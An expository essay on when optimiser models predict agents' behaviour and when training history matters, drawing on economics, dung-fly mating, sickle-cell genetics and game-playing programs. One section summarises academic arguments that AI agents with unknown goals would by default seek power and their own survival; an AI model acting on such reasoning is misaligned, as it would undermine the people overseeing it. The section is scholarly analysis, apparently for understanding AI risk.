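# Modelling trained AI agents as optimisers, and when training history constrains behaviour

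## What it means to model an agent as an optimiser

An optimiser model predicts what an agent will do by assuming that it picks, from its available options, the one that scores best on a stated objective. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as an animal, a firm or a piece of software. Biologists use such models to predict an animal's behaviour from what would leave it the most offspring, and economists use them to predict a firm's output from what would earn it the most profit. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, use them to ask what a trained system would do if it pursued some quantity as well as it could. The models are attractive because someone who knows the objective and the options can work out a prediction without knowing how the agent came to be the way it is.

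Critics doubt that last step. Evolution, markets and machine training all build on what already exists, and an agent built that way can settle far from the best behaviour available to it. If it does, predictions of its behaviour have to take its history into account. Cases can serve as evidence in this dispute only once it is clear what an optimiser model commits its user to and what would count as the model failing.

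### Policy, training, reward and utility

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. The rule can involve chance. For example, a goalkeeper who dives left on sixty per cent of penalties has a policy, even if he can't state it. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that introduces the field to mathematicians, Levine (2026) writes a policy as π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h, where h is everything the agent has seen and done so far.

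In a present-day AI system, a neural network encodes the policy in a very large collection of numbers, which training adjusts. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, and often to improve at mathematics and programming. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a reward function gives the action a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system's training history includes its starting point, all of these stages, and their order.

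Reward and utility are easy to confuse. Reward is a number that the training procedure computes and uses. The person modelling the agent constructs a utility function by assigning numbers to outcomes, giving higher numbers to the outcomes the agent chooses over others. The two may coincide, but Levine notes, citing the alignment researcher Alex Turner, that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt it as its utility in use.

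### Objective, feasible set and beliefs

An optimiser model has three parts. The objective is the quantity that the agent supposedly maximises. The feasible set contains the behaviours that the model counts as open to the agent. The beliefs are the agent's account of how the world works and what state it is in. Levine's formula for a utility maximiser, with the feasible set written in as Π, shows where each of them sits:

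π* = the policy π in Π with the highest E[u(τ)], where τ is drawn from Q_π

Here τ is a complete course of events and u(τ) is its utility. Q_π gives the probability the agent assigns to each course of events under policy π, and E is the average utility, weighted by those probabilities. The optimal policy, π*, is the one with the highest average utility.

Getting any one part wrong can make the prediction wrong. Levine's example for beliefs is a pizza delivery drone. Its goal is harmless, but its map labels a motorway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer who knew the goal but assumed the map was correct would predict the wrong landing place, while someone who saw only the landing might infer a malicious goal.

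The feasible set gets less attention and probably causes as much trouble. Levine calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback, since it requires exact updating of beliefs and a search through an exponentially growing number of possible futures. A modeller who counts every conceivable policy as feasible is predicting an agent that nobody could build, and may predict a chess player better by counting only the moves the player can find in three minutes. A move that is optimal within that smaller set can be a blunder when every policy is allowed, so calling an agent "optimal" means little until the modeller has specified the feasible set.

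### The as-if assumption

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this style of prediction in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". A later volume of commentary with the same title calls the essay the most cited, influential and controversial piece of writing on method in twentieth-century economics.

Friedman supposes that each leaf on a tree is positioned as if it had deliberately sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbours are, and as if it knew the relevant physics and could move at will. If so, leaves should be denser on the south side of a tree, and this difference should be smaller or absent where a hillside or other obstacle shades that side. Friedman thinks it doesn't matter that leaves neither deliberate nor know physics, because the hypothesis is only that they are as dense as they would be if they did. Similarly, he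 says one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player solves the equations of motion, though no player does. He then applies this reasoning to firms, which he takes to behave as if they knew their costs and demand exactly and pushed every activity to the point of greatest expected return.

The as-if assumption is the claim that an optimiser model can predict an agent well even if the agent does no optimising internally and the modeller ignores its history. But Friedman's reasons for trusting the model depend on that history. He argues that sunlight makes leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun, that a pool player who could not reach roughly the right shot would not be an expert, and that firms that stray too far from maximum returns lose resources. *A Tale of Two Classics* also notes that countless hours of play shaped the pool player and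 that selection removed the firms that did not optimise. Biologists have long had a similar debate about how closely selection brings organisms to an optimum.

Friedman also limited the as-if claim, though its users sometimes forget this. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, s = ½gt², predicts the fall of a compact ball from a roof very well and the fall of a feather very badly. Friedman held that a statement of where a formula works is part of the hypothesis. He admitted that he did not know the circumstances in which his hypothesis about leaves works, or how to define them. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki describes the essay, including its as-if claims, as "a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients" from which readers can assemble several positions. The useful version for prediction is the one that states where the as-if claim works.

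### What competition selects

Three years before Friedman's essay, Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) explained how an economist could predict the behaviour of firms that do not maximise anything. When the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible results. One action may have both a higher average profit and a greater chance of ruin than another, so "maximise profit" does not tell a manager which to choose. The market still selects among firms, because profitable firms continue and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their owners were thinking.

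In his illustration, travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving after a while, even though none of them planned their route. In a second illustration, closer to real economics, wages rise and every businessman, when asked, says that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour, as an economist would predict, even though no individual firm changed.

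That prediction is about a population, and Alchian says outright that it does not claim that any particular firm will change. His argument can't be applied unchanged to forecasting the behaviour of one trained AI system, because there may be no population of competing systems to replace it when it does badly.

Alchian also supplied the first objection to reading his argument as a proof of optimisation. Survival requires positive profits, not maximum profits, just as the fastest runner present wins a race even if nobody in it tries hard. How common a behaviour becomes depends both on how likely it is to be tried and on how likely it is to survive once tried, and he saw no general reason for the two to go together. Suppose the best practice gives a firm a 90 per cent chance of survival but only one firm in ten thousand finds it, while a mediocre practice gives a 50 per cent chance and one firm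 in ten adopts it. After one round of selection, the mediocre survivors outnumber the excellent ones by more than five hundred to one. Repeated rounds would help the better practice if the firms that had it grew or others copied it, but selection cannot spread a practice that no firm has tried.

Trial and error by a single firm has the same weakness. Alchian compares the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. If it only moves upwards, it can get stuck on top of one rock, since reaching the top of the mound may require climbing down first. Alchian adds that a changing environment makes things worse, because the firm can no longer compare the results of different actions. Long survival does not show skill either. He cites a calculation by the French mathematician Émile Borel that if two million Parisians were paired off to toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, with each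 pair playing until the two were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

The economist Sidney Winter later also questioned how a firm that finds the profitable action without knowing why it works would keep doing it, or how other firms would learn it. Where competition is weak, firms are under little pressure in any case. Alchian allowed in a footnote that readers might take his paper as a reason why the profit-maximising model predicts well, but reminded them that he had pointed out the dangers. His argument gives the as-if assumption some support where many variants compete, the environment is stable and successful behaviour is passed on, but much less elsewhere.

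### A forecast about AI that leaves history out

For AI systems, the selection argument usually takes another form. Levine connects it to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, they do not flip abruptly when a probability changes slightly, and mixing both lotteries with the same third one does not change which it prefers. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent whose preferences do run in a circle will pay for a series of trades that returns it to what it first held, and so end up poorer. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that behave like maximisers.

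In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is sceptical of arguments of this kind, but he adopts the assumption because it is standard in the literature. He asks what it implies about an agent whose goals are unknown. The question comes from a claim by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, serve almost any final goal. If power is one of them, one could forecast, without knowing anything about an AI agent's training, that it would seek power.

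To represent ignorance, Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, must not rule out any utility function, and must have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The agent then moves through a decision tree, where it chooses at some points and chance determines what happens at others. Its power at a given point depends on the lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about from there. Tarsney makes this precise in four ways and proves a result for each. In the table, the agent chooses between situation X and situation Y.

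| Definition of power | X gives strictly more power than Y when | What the random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | Chooses X more often than Y |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X includes Y's lotteries, plus others, after some swap of outcomes | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
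| Permuted interiority | X extends Y's range in every direction after some swap of outcomes | Chooses X more often than Y |

These results apply to survival and free information. Under slight idealisation, an agent that survives could do nothing and obtain whatever lottery would have followed its destruction. Survival therefore leaves it at least as many lotteries as destruction does, and normally more. Free information also leaves the agent at least as many lotteries, since it can always ignore the information. If one situation is better than another by interiority, a maximiser will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the better one.

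Real choices are rarely this easy to rank by power, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict the random agent. A simple version of his proof uses three outcomes. In situation X, the agent can rule out one outcome and face even odds on the other two. In situation Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent with utility 1 for two of the outcomes and 0 for the third prefers X, where it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, compared with 4/5 in Y. An agent with utility 1 for only one outcome and 0 for the others prefers Y, where its chance of getting that outcome is 3/5, compared with 1/2 in X. Which situation is better therefore depends on the agent's utilities, which can't be determined from the idea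 of power alone.

Tarsney thinks that the forecast applies most strongly to agents with a real chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would seek such power unless they already expect to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. In a world of many competing powers, like the present human one, the result may be rather uninformative. He also says explicitly that he has given no reason to think that the goals of actual AI agents resemble a random draw.

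Tarsney sets out to analyse power without appealing to history, but concludes that a notion of power that ignores how a class of agents acquires its utility functions will either leave some situations unranked or fail to be predictive. For AI systems, whatever goals they have come mostly from training.

### Why the objective has to come first

An optimiser model can also go wrong by ruling nothing out. For any record of behaviour, however erratic, a modeller can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of actions and 0 to every other, and the agent will have maximised it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) states that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when it applies to whole trajectories or histories of action. The function fits perfectly because the modeller wrote it after seeing the behaviour, so it cannot be used to predict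 what the agent will do next.

A constant utility function also makes the model vacuous. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that if every outcome has equal utility, everything counts as an agent, since no action could have done better. Such a model makes no false predictions because it rules out no behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot affect where the cheese goes, so it does as well by its supposed goal as it can, and an unqualified behavioural definition counts it as pursuing cheese. A definition could exclude goals that a system cannot affect. But the paper also considers a mouse whose choices change the state of the world, but only between states of equal utility, and it is less clear what "affect" should mean in that case.

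The remedy is to fix the objective before looking at the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this formally by starting from a known utility function, or a stated class of them, and deriving a model of the expected behaviour. A class is enough if it excludes something. For example, "any objective on which more money is better" still predicts that an agent will take ten pounds over eight. Tarsney's results are not vacuous for a similar reason. His agent attaches utility only to final outcomes and keeps the same utility function across all decision trees, and he assigns complete indifference a probability of zero.

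Fixing an agent's objective does not quite constrain the model enough, because a modeller who can choose the agent's beliefs afterwards regains most of the freedom to fit its behaviour. Levine points out that many combinations of goal and world model are consistent with the same behaviour. This is called underdetermination, meaning that several accounts fit everything observed so far but imply different future behaviour.

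### Four explanations for a failed prediction

Suppose a delivery agent can take either of two routes. Route A pays 10 and route B pays 8. The modeller fixes pay as the objective, treats both routes as feasible and assumes the agent knows what each one pays. The model predicts route A, but the agent takes route B. There are four possible explanations.

1. The agent has a different objective. Perhaps it also counts the traffic on route A as a cost of 4, so that A is worth 6 to it and B is worth 8.
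2. The agent has false beliefs. The road is always open, but the agent takes route A to be closed, with no pay, one day in three. It expects 10 × 2/3, or about 6.7, from A.
3. Route A is outside the feasible set. The van is too tall for a tunnel on the way, or finding the route takes a calculation that the agent cannot do.
4. Training never reached route A. The agent could drive it and would earn 10. But suppose that it began training with a policy that took A once in a thousand trips, and that training lasted two hundred trips. The chance that it never tried A even once is 0.999²⁰⁰, about 82 per cent, and reward for each trip along B would have made A rarer still.

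An agent with a different objective, false beliefs or a smaller feasible set still fits an optimiser model once the modeller corrects that part of the model. The agent's history may well explain where the odd belief or extra cost came from, but the modeller doesn't need it to predict what the agent will do. By contrast, an agent whose training never reached A drives B, the worse road, even though its objective is pay, both roads are open, and it has no false belief that would favour B.

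One observed trip cannot separate these accounts, so we need to observe more trips under changed conditions. Suppose the pay on A rises step by step. The agent that subtracts 4 for traffic switches to A when the pay passes 12, because 12 − 4 = 8, the pay on B. The agent that expects closures one day in three also switches at 12, because 12 × 2/3 = 8. But if B pays 16, the traffic-averse agent switches at 20 and the misinformed agent at 24. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalises this method. If we know the agent's utility function, and the agent chooses nearly optimally under a wide range of interventions on its environment, we can use its switching points to infer an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. Without a known utility function, we are back to comparing pairs of goals and beliefs.

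An agent that has simply learned to drive B may ignore the new prices, and so will one whose van does not fit the tunnel. To tell the two apart, the modeller has to intervene in training by sending the agent down A a few times so that reward can reinforce that choice. The agent should come to prefer A if it merely hadn't tried it, but no amount of reward will help if A is infeasible.

The optimiser model can still account for B if the feasible set includes only behaviours that training could reach, because B is the optimum within that set. This restriction is fair if the modeller can list the reachable behaviours before observing the agent. But making that list requires knowing the starting policy, the number of trips and the order of the rewards, which is the history that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

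## Dung flies and the fitness-maximising animal

Biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether they can predict an animal's behaviour from its fitness, roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave, without tracing how the behaviour evolved. One of the most exact tests comes from the yellow dung fly, which mates on and around fresh cowpats. The biologist Geoff Parker, who began publishing on the fly in 1970, could predict how many minutes a male would copulate and compare the prediction with observed times.

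### Staying with one female or searching for the next

Dung flies reach a fresh cowpat within minutes, and males arrive sooner and in larger numbers than females. A male seizes a female as soon as he detects her and copulates with her, usually in the grass nearby. He then stays mounted on her while she lays her eggs in the dung, which keeps other males away. Almost every female arrives already carrying sperm from earlier matings, so a male's sperm has to displace it (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020, *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*).

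Parker needed to know how many more eggs a male fertilises by mating for longer. In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, he recalls that he had no genetic markers, so he irradiated some males with cobalt-60. Their sperm still fertilised eggs but the eggs did not hatch, which let him work out each male's share. On average, the last male to mate fertilised over 80 per cent of the eggs the female had yet to lay. When Parker interrupted matings at different points, he found that each extra minute added fewer fertilisations than the one before.

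A male can't look for another female during those extra minutes of copulation. Parker measured this loss in fertilised eggs, the same unit as the gain. Males in his study population fertilised an average of 0.23 eggs per minute of reproductive activity, so each extra minute meant forgoing roughly that many eggs elsewhere.

### The marginal value calculation

The objective in Parker's model is the number of eggs fertilised per minute over a whole cycle of searching, copulating and guarding. The feasible set is every possible length of copulation. If t is the time spent copulating, T the time spent searching and guarding, and g(t) the share of a female's eggs that the male fertilises, he should choose the t that gives the highest value of

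g(t) / (t + T)

Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, use the curve g(t) = 1 − e^(−ct) for the proportion of eggs that the last male fertilises after copulating for time t, where c is the proportional rate of sperm transfer. They find that c × t is about 2.2 for males of all sizes, so the last male fertilises about 89 per cent of the eggs. An average copulation lasts about 36 minutes, so c is about 2.2/36, or 0.061 per minute. The table uses T = 155 minutes, an illustrative value that agrees with the published prediction.

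| Minutes copulating | Share of eggs fertilised | Minutes in the whole cycle | Clutches fertilised per 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 175 | 0.403 |
| 30 | 84% | 185 | 0.454 |
| 36 | 89% | 191 | 0.466 |
| 42 | 92% | 197 | 0.469 |
| 50 | 95% | 205 | 0.465 |
| 60 | 97% | 215 | 0.453 |

The male does best to stay with a female for 42 minutes. After 20 minutes, one more minute would fertilise another 1.8 per cent of her eggs, while the best complete cycle averages only 0.47 per cent of a clutch per minute, so he should stay. After 60 minutes, one more minute would add less than 0.2 per cent, so he should already have left. At 42 minutes the two rates are equal. The general rule, called the marginal value theorem, came from work on foraging. An animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there drops to the average rate it can get over the whole cycle of travelling and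 feeding.

Simmons and colleagues report that the model, built from egg-hatching rates and search times, predicted 42 minutes and that males copulate for around 36. The table suggests some caution about this seemingly impressive match, because any duration from 30 to 60 minutes comes within 4 per cent of the best possible rate. A male who leaves at 36 minutes loses less than 1 per cent, so there would be hardly any selection against him. The fitness argument rules out only much shorter or much longer copulations, such as one of ten minutes, which would reduce a male's rate by about two fifths.

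Changing the conditions gives a more demanding test. If T doubles to 310 minutes, the best duration rises from 42 minutes to about 51, so animals should stay longer when the next opportunity is further away. Stewart Calculus, a textbook's companion site, describes an experiment in which bumblebees spent longer on each flower after researchers moved the flowers further apart. In dung flies, small males transfer sperm more slowly than large ones and take longer to find and guard a female. Both differences favour longer copulation, and small males do copulate for longer. Males also stay longer with larger females, which carry more eggs. Simmons and colleagues report that a later version of the model matched both the slope and the level of this relationship.

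The calculation ignores the fact that a male's gain depends partly on what other males do. In his first model, Parker therefore looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning a duration that no rare male can improve on by using a different one once the whole population has adopted it. The observed duration lay within the range this model predicted. The dependence on other males was weak, so the simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Neither version uses information about the fly's ancestors.

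### The phenotypic gambit

Parker's calculation doesn't include genes either, although selection can change copulation time only by changing which genes are common. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen coined the term "phenotypic gambit" for the assumption that makes this omission possible. *The phenotypic gambit* (Rubin, 2016) defines it as the assumption that we can ignore genetics and work out how a population will evolve from the fitness of its phenotypes, the traits organisms actually show. With this assumption, biologists can make predictions without studying inheritance, much as economists can use Friedman's as-if argument to avoid studying how managers think. As in a chess gambit, the biologist gives up something for an advantage, in this case giving up genetic realism to make predictions about the many behaviours whose genetics nobody knows.

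The bet often succeeds because many genes, each with a small effect, influence most behaviour. Some males probably already carry gene variants that make them copulate a little longer, so if longer copulation would bring a male more offspring, selection can raise the average in small steps. Hammerstein (1996) offers a further reason, which he calls the streetcar theory of evolution. A streetcar makes several temporary stops before its last one. Similarly, genetics may hold a population at a poor phenotype for a while, but a new mutation can set it moving again, and it stops for good only at a phenotype that no mutation can improve on.

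Neither reason amounts to a proof. Birch (2015) collects textbook statements that natural selection maximises fitness and points out that population genetics, the mathematics of how gene frequencies change, is far from justifying them in any simple way. Grafen himself thought the link needed work, and his *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* proposes to justify optimisation models by establishing a precise correspondence between the equations of population genetics and an individual that maximises something. Rubin is more pessimistic. She argues that the way genes map onto phenotypes can change the course of evolution as well as its speed, so the gambit may predict the wrong outcome even in the long run.

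### A best phenotype that does not breed true

The sickle-cell allele shows how the gambit can fail. This allele, or gene variant, alters haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Everyone has two copies of the gene. People with one sickle copy (S) and one ordinary copy (A) have considerable protection against malaria, while people with two sickle copies have sickle-cell disease. Suppose, for illustration, that where malaria is common, the fitness of AA is 0.8, that of AS is 1.0 and that of SS is 0.2.

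Selection cannot fill the population with the protected AS type, because on average only half the children of two AS parents are AS, while a quarter are AA and a quarter are SS. If everyone were AS, the population's mean fitness would be 1.0, but the mean fitness of its children would be only 0.75. Someone who looked only at phenotypes would miss this and expect the AS type to take over.

To find where the population does settle, follow the alleles. Let q be the share of all copies that are S. With random mating, an S copy finds itself paired with an A copy with probability 1 − q and with another S copy with probability q, so its average fitness is 1.0(1 − q) + 0.2q. The average fitness of an A copy is 0.8(1 − q) + 1.0q. When S is rare, almost every S copy sits in a protected person, and S spreads. As it becomes common, more S copies meet each other in people with the disease. The spread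 stops when the two averages are equal:

0.8(1 − q) + 1.0q = 1.0(1 − q) + 0.2q, which gives q = 0.2

At that point, 64 per cent of people are AA, 32 per cent are AS and 4 per cent are SS. The mean fitness is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.84. Only about a third of the population has the fittest genotype, and further selection won't raise that share.

In *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober use heterozygote advantage, where the mixed genotype is the fittest, to distinguish the claim that selection is an important cause from the claim that it is the only important one. Selection is clearly important here, since nobody could predict the 20 per cent without it, but it doesn't follow that other causes are unimportant or that the population reaches its best phenotype.

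How bad this is for the optimiser model depends on the feasible set. Under random mating, mean fitness is highest when q is 0.2, so a modeller who treats only randomly mating populations as feasible predicts the outcome correctly. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2008) use sickle-cell disease as a case study in *Adaptationism and the adaptive landscape*, where they argue that much of the dispute about optimality depends on the grain at which people describe evolution. Described by its allele frequencies, the population is at the optimum, even though 68 per cent of the people in it have an inferior genotype.

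Inheritance constrains the outcome in this example, but the population's past does not. The population ends at 20 per cent S whether it starts at 1 per cent or 60 per cent. To predict the outcome, a biologist needs to know the rules of inheritance but not the starting percentage, as long as both alleles were present.

### Behaviour left over from earlier surroundings

History becomes important when the environment changes. If malaria disappears, AA people have a fitness of 1.0, the same as AS people, while SS people stay at 0.2. The fittest population now has no S alleles. But selection can act against S only in people with two copies, and they are few. The share of S falls from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent in two generations and is still about 8 per cent after ten, or about 250 years for humans. About one person in seven would then still carry a single copy. Two populations in identical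 malaria-free environments can therefore have different shares of S just because one lost its malaria earlier. Someone who knows only the present fitnesses would wrongly predict that neither population has any S.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about behaviour. In his view, organisms carry out adaptations that worked for their ancestors rather than pursue fitness itself. His example is the human taste for sugar and fat, which served people well when calories were scarce. Sugar is now cheap, and eating a lot of it does harm. If people maximised fitness, their appetite for sweets should have fallen as the harm grew, but it has stayed about the same, as we would expect if they were carrying out an old adaptation.

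Parker's own experiments fit Yudkowsky's description. The irradiated males could have no surviving offspring from the eggs they fertilised, but they still mated, which let Parker use them to label sperm. A male that pursued offspring, and knew his condition, would have had no reason to spend half an hour copulating. On an ordinary cowpat, a fly with a good inherited rule would leave at about the same time as a fly that calculated its fitness. The two would behave differently only in unusual conditions, so the as-if assumption can be right about dung flies in a Bristol pasture and wrong about the same flies in a laboratory.

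### The behavioural gambit

Many animals also adjust their behaviour during their lives. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) point out in *Exposing the behavioral gambit* that animals do this partly through psychological mechanisms such as learning. Standard optimality models leave these mechanisms out and so assume that they don't prevent an animal from behaving in the best way. Fawcett and colleagues call this assumption the behavioural gambit, after Grafen's. The models need it in addition to Grafen's because, even if genes allow an excellent learning rule to evolve, the rule might still lead a particular animal to a poor choice.

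An experiment on house sparrows, *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* (2013), shows how this could happen. The birds searched for millet seeds in small wells filled with coloured sand. A green well held about 80 seeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a yellow well always held one seed. Green wells therefore held about eight seeds on average, so a model of the sparrows as maximising expected food would predict that they choose green.

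But a sparrow has to find this out by digging. The chance that ten green wells are all empty is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, while ten yellow wells would give the bird ten seeds. A sparrow that repeats whatever has worked so far could easily give up on green before its first success, and would then learn nothing more about it. Two birds with the same genes and the same learning rule could end up with opposite preferences because one got lucky early. One would need to know what a particular bird found in its first few wells to predict which colour it will choose.

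A modeller can instead optimise the learning rule rather than the choice. Selection acts on the rule, and a rule that sometimes fails with green sand may do very well across all the feeding places that sparrows normally meet. This is reasonable, but the model then predicts how a population of learners will tend to behave across many environments. Predicting what one bird will do in one aviary still requires information about that bird's experience.

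### Constraint and untested stories

The most famous attack on optimality thinking in biology is Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering spaces that form wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that the spaces look as if they were designed for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are also by-products of structure. They argued that an animal's inherited body plan and way of developing limit the changes open to it so strongly that these limits may explain more than selection does.

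Gould and Lewontin also objected to how biologists argued. They described an adaptationist who divides an organism into separate traits and proposes a story about what each one is for. If a trait is less than ideal, he calls it a compromise with some other need, and so explains imperfection as a product of adaptation too. If one story fails, he tries another. They complained that a story often only had to be plausible to be accepted.

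Dung fly research has produced at least one story of this sort. In the 1990s, some experiments suggested that females chose among stored sperm so that their offspring would have the version of a metabolic enzyme best suited to a sunny or a shaded part of the dung. Early field studies supported the idea. Later, researchers shaped cowpats with a sunny side and a shady side, let females lay on them and identified the offspring's fathers. They found no sign that paternity differed between the sides. Simmons and colleagues conclude that claims of this kind of choice in dung flies remain unsubstantiated. Adaptive stories can be tested, at least when they are this specific, and the evidence does not support all of them.

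Biologists disagree about how much of the 1979 critique survives. Queller (1995) thinks others had already answered its arguments well, and attributes its lasting appeal to its rhetorical brilliance. Gould later said, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, that the target was the belief that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself. The sickle-cell example makes that narrower criticism hard to dispute, but it remains unclear how often constraints matter for a given kind of trait. An argument from cathedrals can't settle that question, and the answer may well differ between copulation time in flies and the number of limbs in mammals.

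### Does adding constraints leave the model testable?

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, went further than Gould and Lewontin. They argued that we should not expect animals to be optimal, and that nobody could test whether they are. When a prediction fails, the modeller can always say that the animal faces a limit the model left out.

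Parker and the biologist John Maynard Smith accepted part of this in a 1990 review but denied that it was a problem. In their view, biologists use an optimality model to test particular hypotheses about what an animal maximises and what constrains it, taking optimality itself as a working assumption. If males had copulated for two hours, Parker would have concluded that he had misjudged the gain curve, the search time or the objective, which correspond to three of the possible causes of the delivery agent's failed prediction. Philosophers have since defended this use of the models. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) argues that they are worth having whether or not adaptationism is true, and *Optimality Explanations* notes that few if any biologists use them to test adaptationism.

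The reply is a fair description of what biologists do, but the practice it describes limits what their models can show. Godfrey-Smith, in *Three kinds of adaptationism*, calls the claim that selection really has such power over organisms "empirical adaptationism", and says that only scientific investigation can decide it. If a biologist assumes optimality in every model and revises something else after every failure, a long list of fitted models is no evidence for that claim, or that the next animal will behave optimally. For prediction, the useful evidence is how often models were right before anyone revised them.

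A model can be revised honestly after it fails, as work on dung flies shows. An early model of how male size affects copulation time assumed that incoming sperm directly pushed rival sperm out of the female's storage organs. It fitted well except for very small males, for which it predicted much longer copulations than anyone observed. One team then examined the tissues of mating flies, and another, which included Parker, traced labelled sperm. They found that the male delivers sperm to a separate chamber, from which the female's own movements pass it into storage. A new model that included this two-stage transfer, with measured values, came close to the observed durations for males of every size. Unlike an invented fitness penalty for small males, the added constraint had independent evidence. That evidence came from the anatomy of living flies, so nobody had to reconstruct how the anatomy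 evolved.

An added constraint is also justified if it leads to new predictions that could fail. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* adds a male's sperm reserves and the time of day to the calculation. The resulting model makes two predictions that are easy to test: males on a poor diet should accept fewer matings, and testes should shrink over the course of a day.

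Matings away from dung are a weaker case. In experiments without dung, copulations last about 10 per cent longer. If every male is equally likely to meet virgin females at the dung and elsewhere, the model predicts shorter copulations away from dung, because the female will probably mate again before she lays. If some males specialise in mating elsewhere, and take longer to find each female there, the model predicts longer copulations. Field studies suggest that the smallest males do specialise, so the second assumption has some independent support. But if the copulations had turned out shorter, researchers could have explained them with the first assumption. To test the model properly, they would have to measure how often males meet females in each place, commit to one assumption, and only then time the copulations.

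## A poker program close to its optimum and a Go program far from it

The rules of a board or card game state what counts as winning and which moves are legal, so the objective and the feasible set are much less open to dispute than in biology, where researchers have to estimate, for example, what a fly gains from another minute of copulation. Researchers can then measure how far a player is from the optimum, or at least show that the distance is large. This distance is very different for two programs that learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. Cepheus, a poker program from the University of Alberta, is so close to the optimum that a person could not reliably detect the difference in a lifetime of play. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, loses most of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

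### Exploitability

Both games have two players, and whatever one wins the other loses. Such a game has a value, the average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent by playing optimally. A policy's exploitability is how much more than this value an opponent wins on average by playing the best response to it. If both players' policies have zero exploitability, neither player can gain by switching, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

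In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is zero. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. That opponent gains 0.25 points per game, which is the player's exploitability. An opponent who always plays scissors loses 0.25 points per game to the same player, and one who chooses at random breaks even, so neither would notice the player's weakness.

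An optimiser model of a game player therefore has to specify the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against someone who always plays rock is to play paper. If the opponent could be anyone, the optimum is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, although this wins nothing on average against the player who always plays rock. Cepheus's designers also wanted a policy that was safe against any opponent.

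### Learning poker by reducing regret

Cepheus plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts about 1.4 × 10¹³ situations in which a player must act, after merging those that differ only in the names of the suits.

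Regret is the extra payoff a player would have earned by making the best single choice every time, judged in hindsight. Cepheus learned with a rule called regret-matching+. The rule keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the policy in use, and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. The next policy chooses each action in proportion to its total. Here are two rounds of rock-paper-scissors under this rule:

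| Round | Opponent plays | Total for rock | Total for paper | Total for scissors | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | One third each |
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always paper |
| 2 | Scissors | 2 | 1 | 1 | Half rock, a quarter each of the others |

In round 1, random play earns zero on average against rock. Paper would have earned 1 more and scissors 1 less, but the reset keeps the total for scissors at zero. In round 2, paper loses a point to scissors, while rock would have earned 2 more and scissors 1 more. Without the reset, the total for scissors would only have risen from −1 to zero, and the player would still not use it. The reset lets a player return at once to an action that has started to work.

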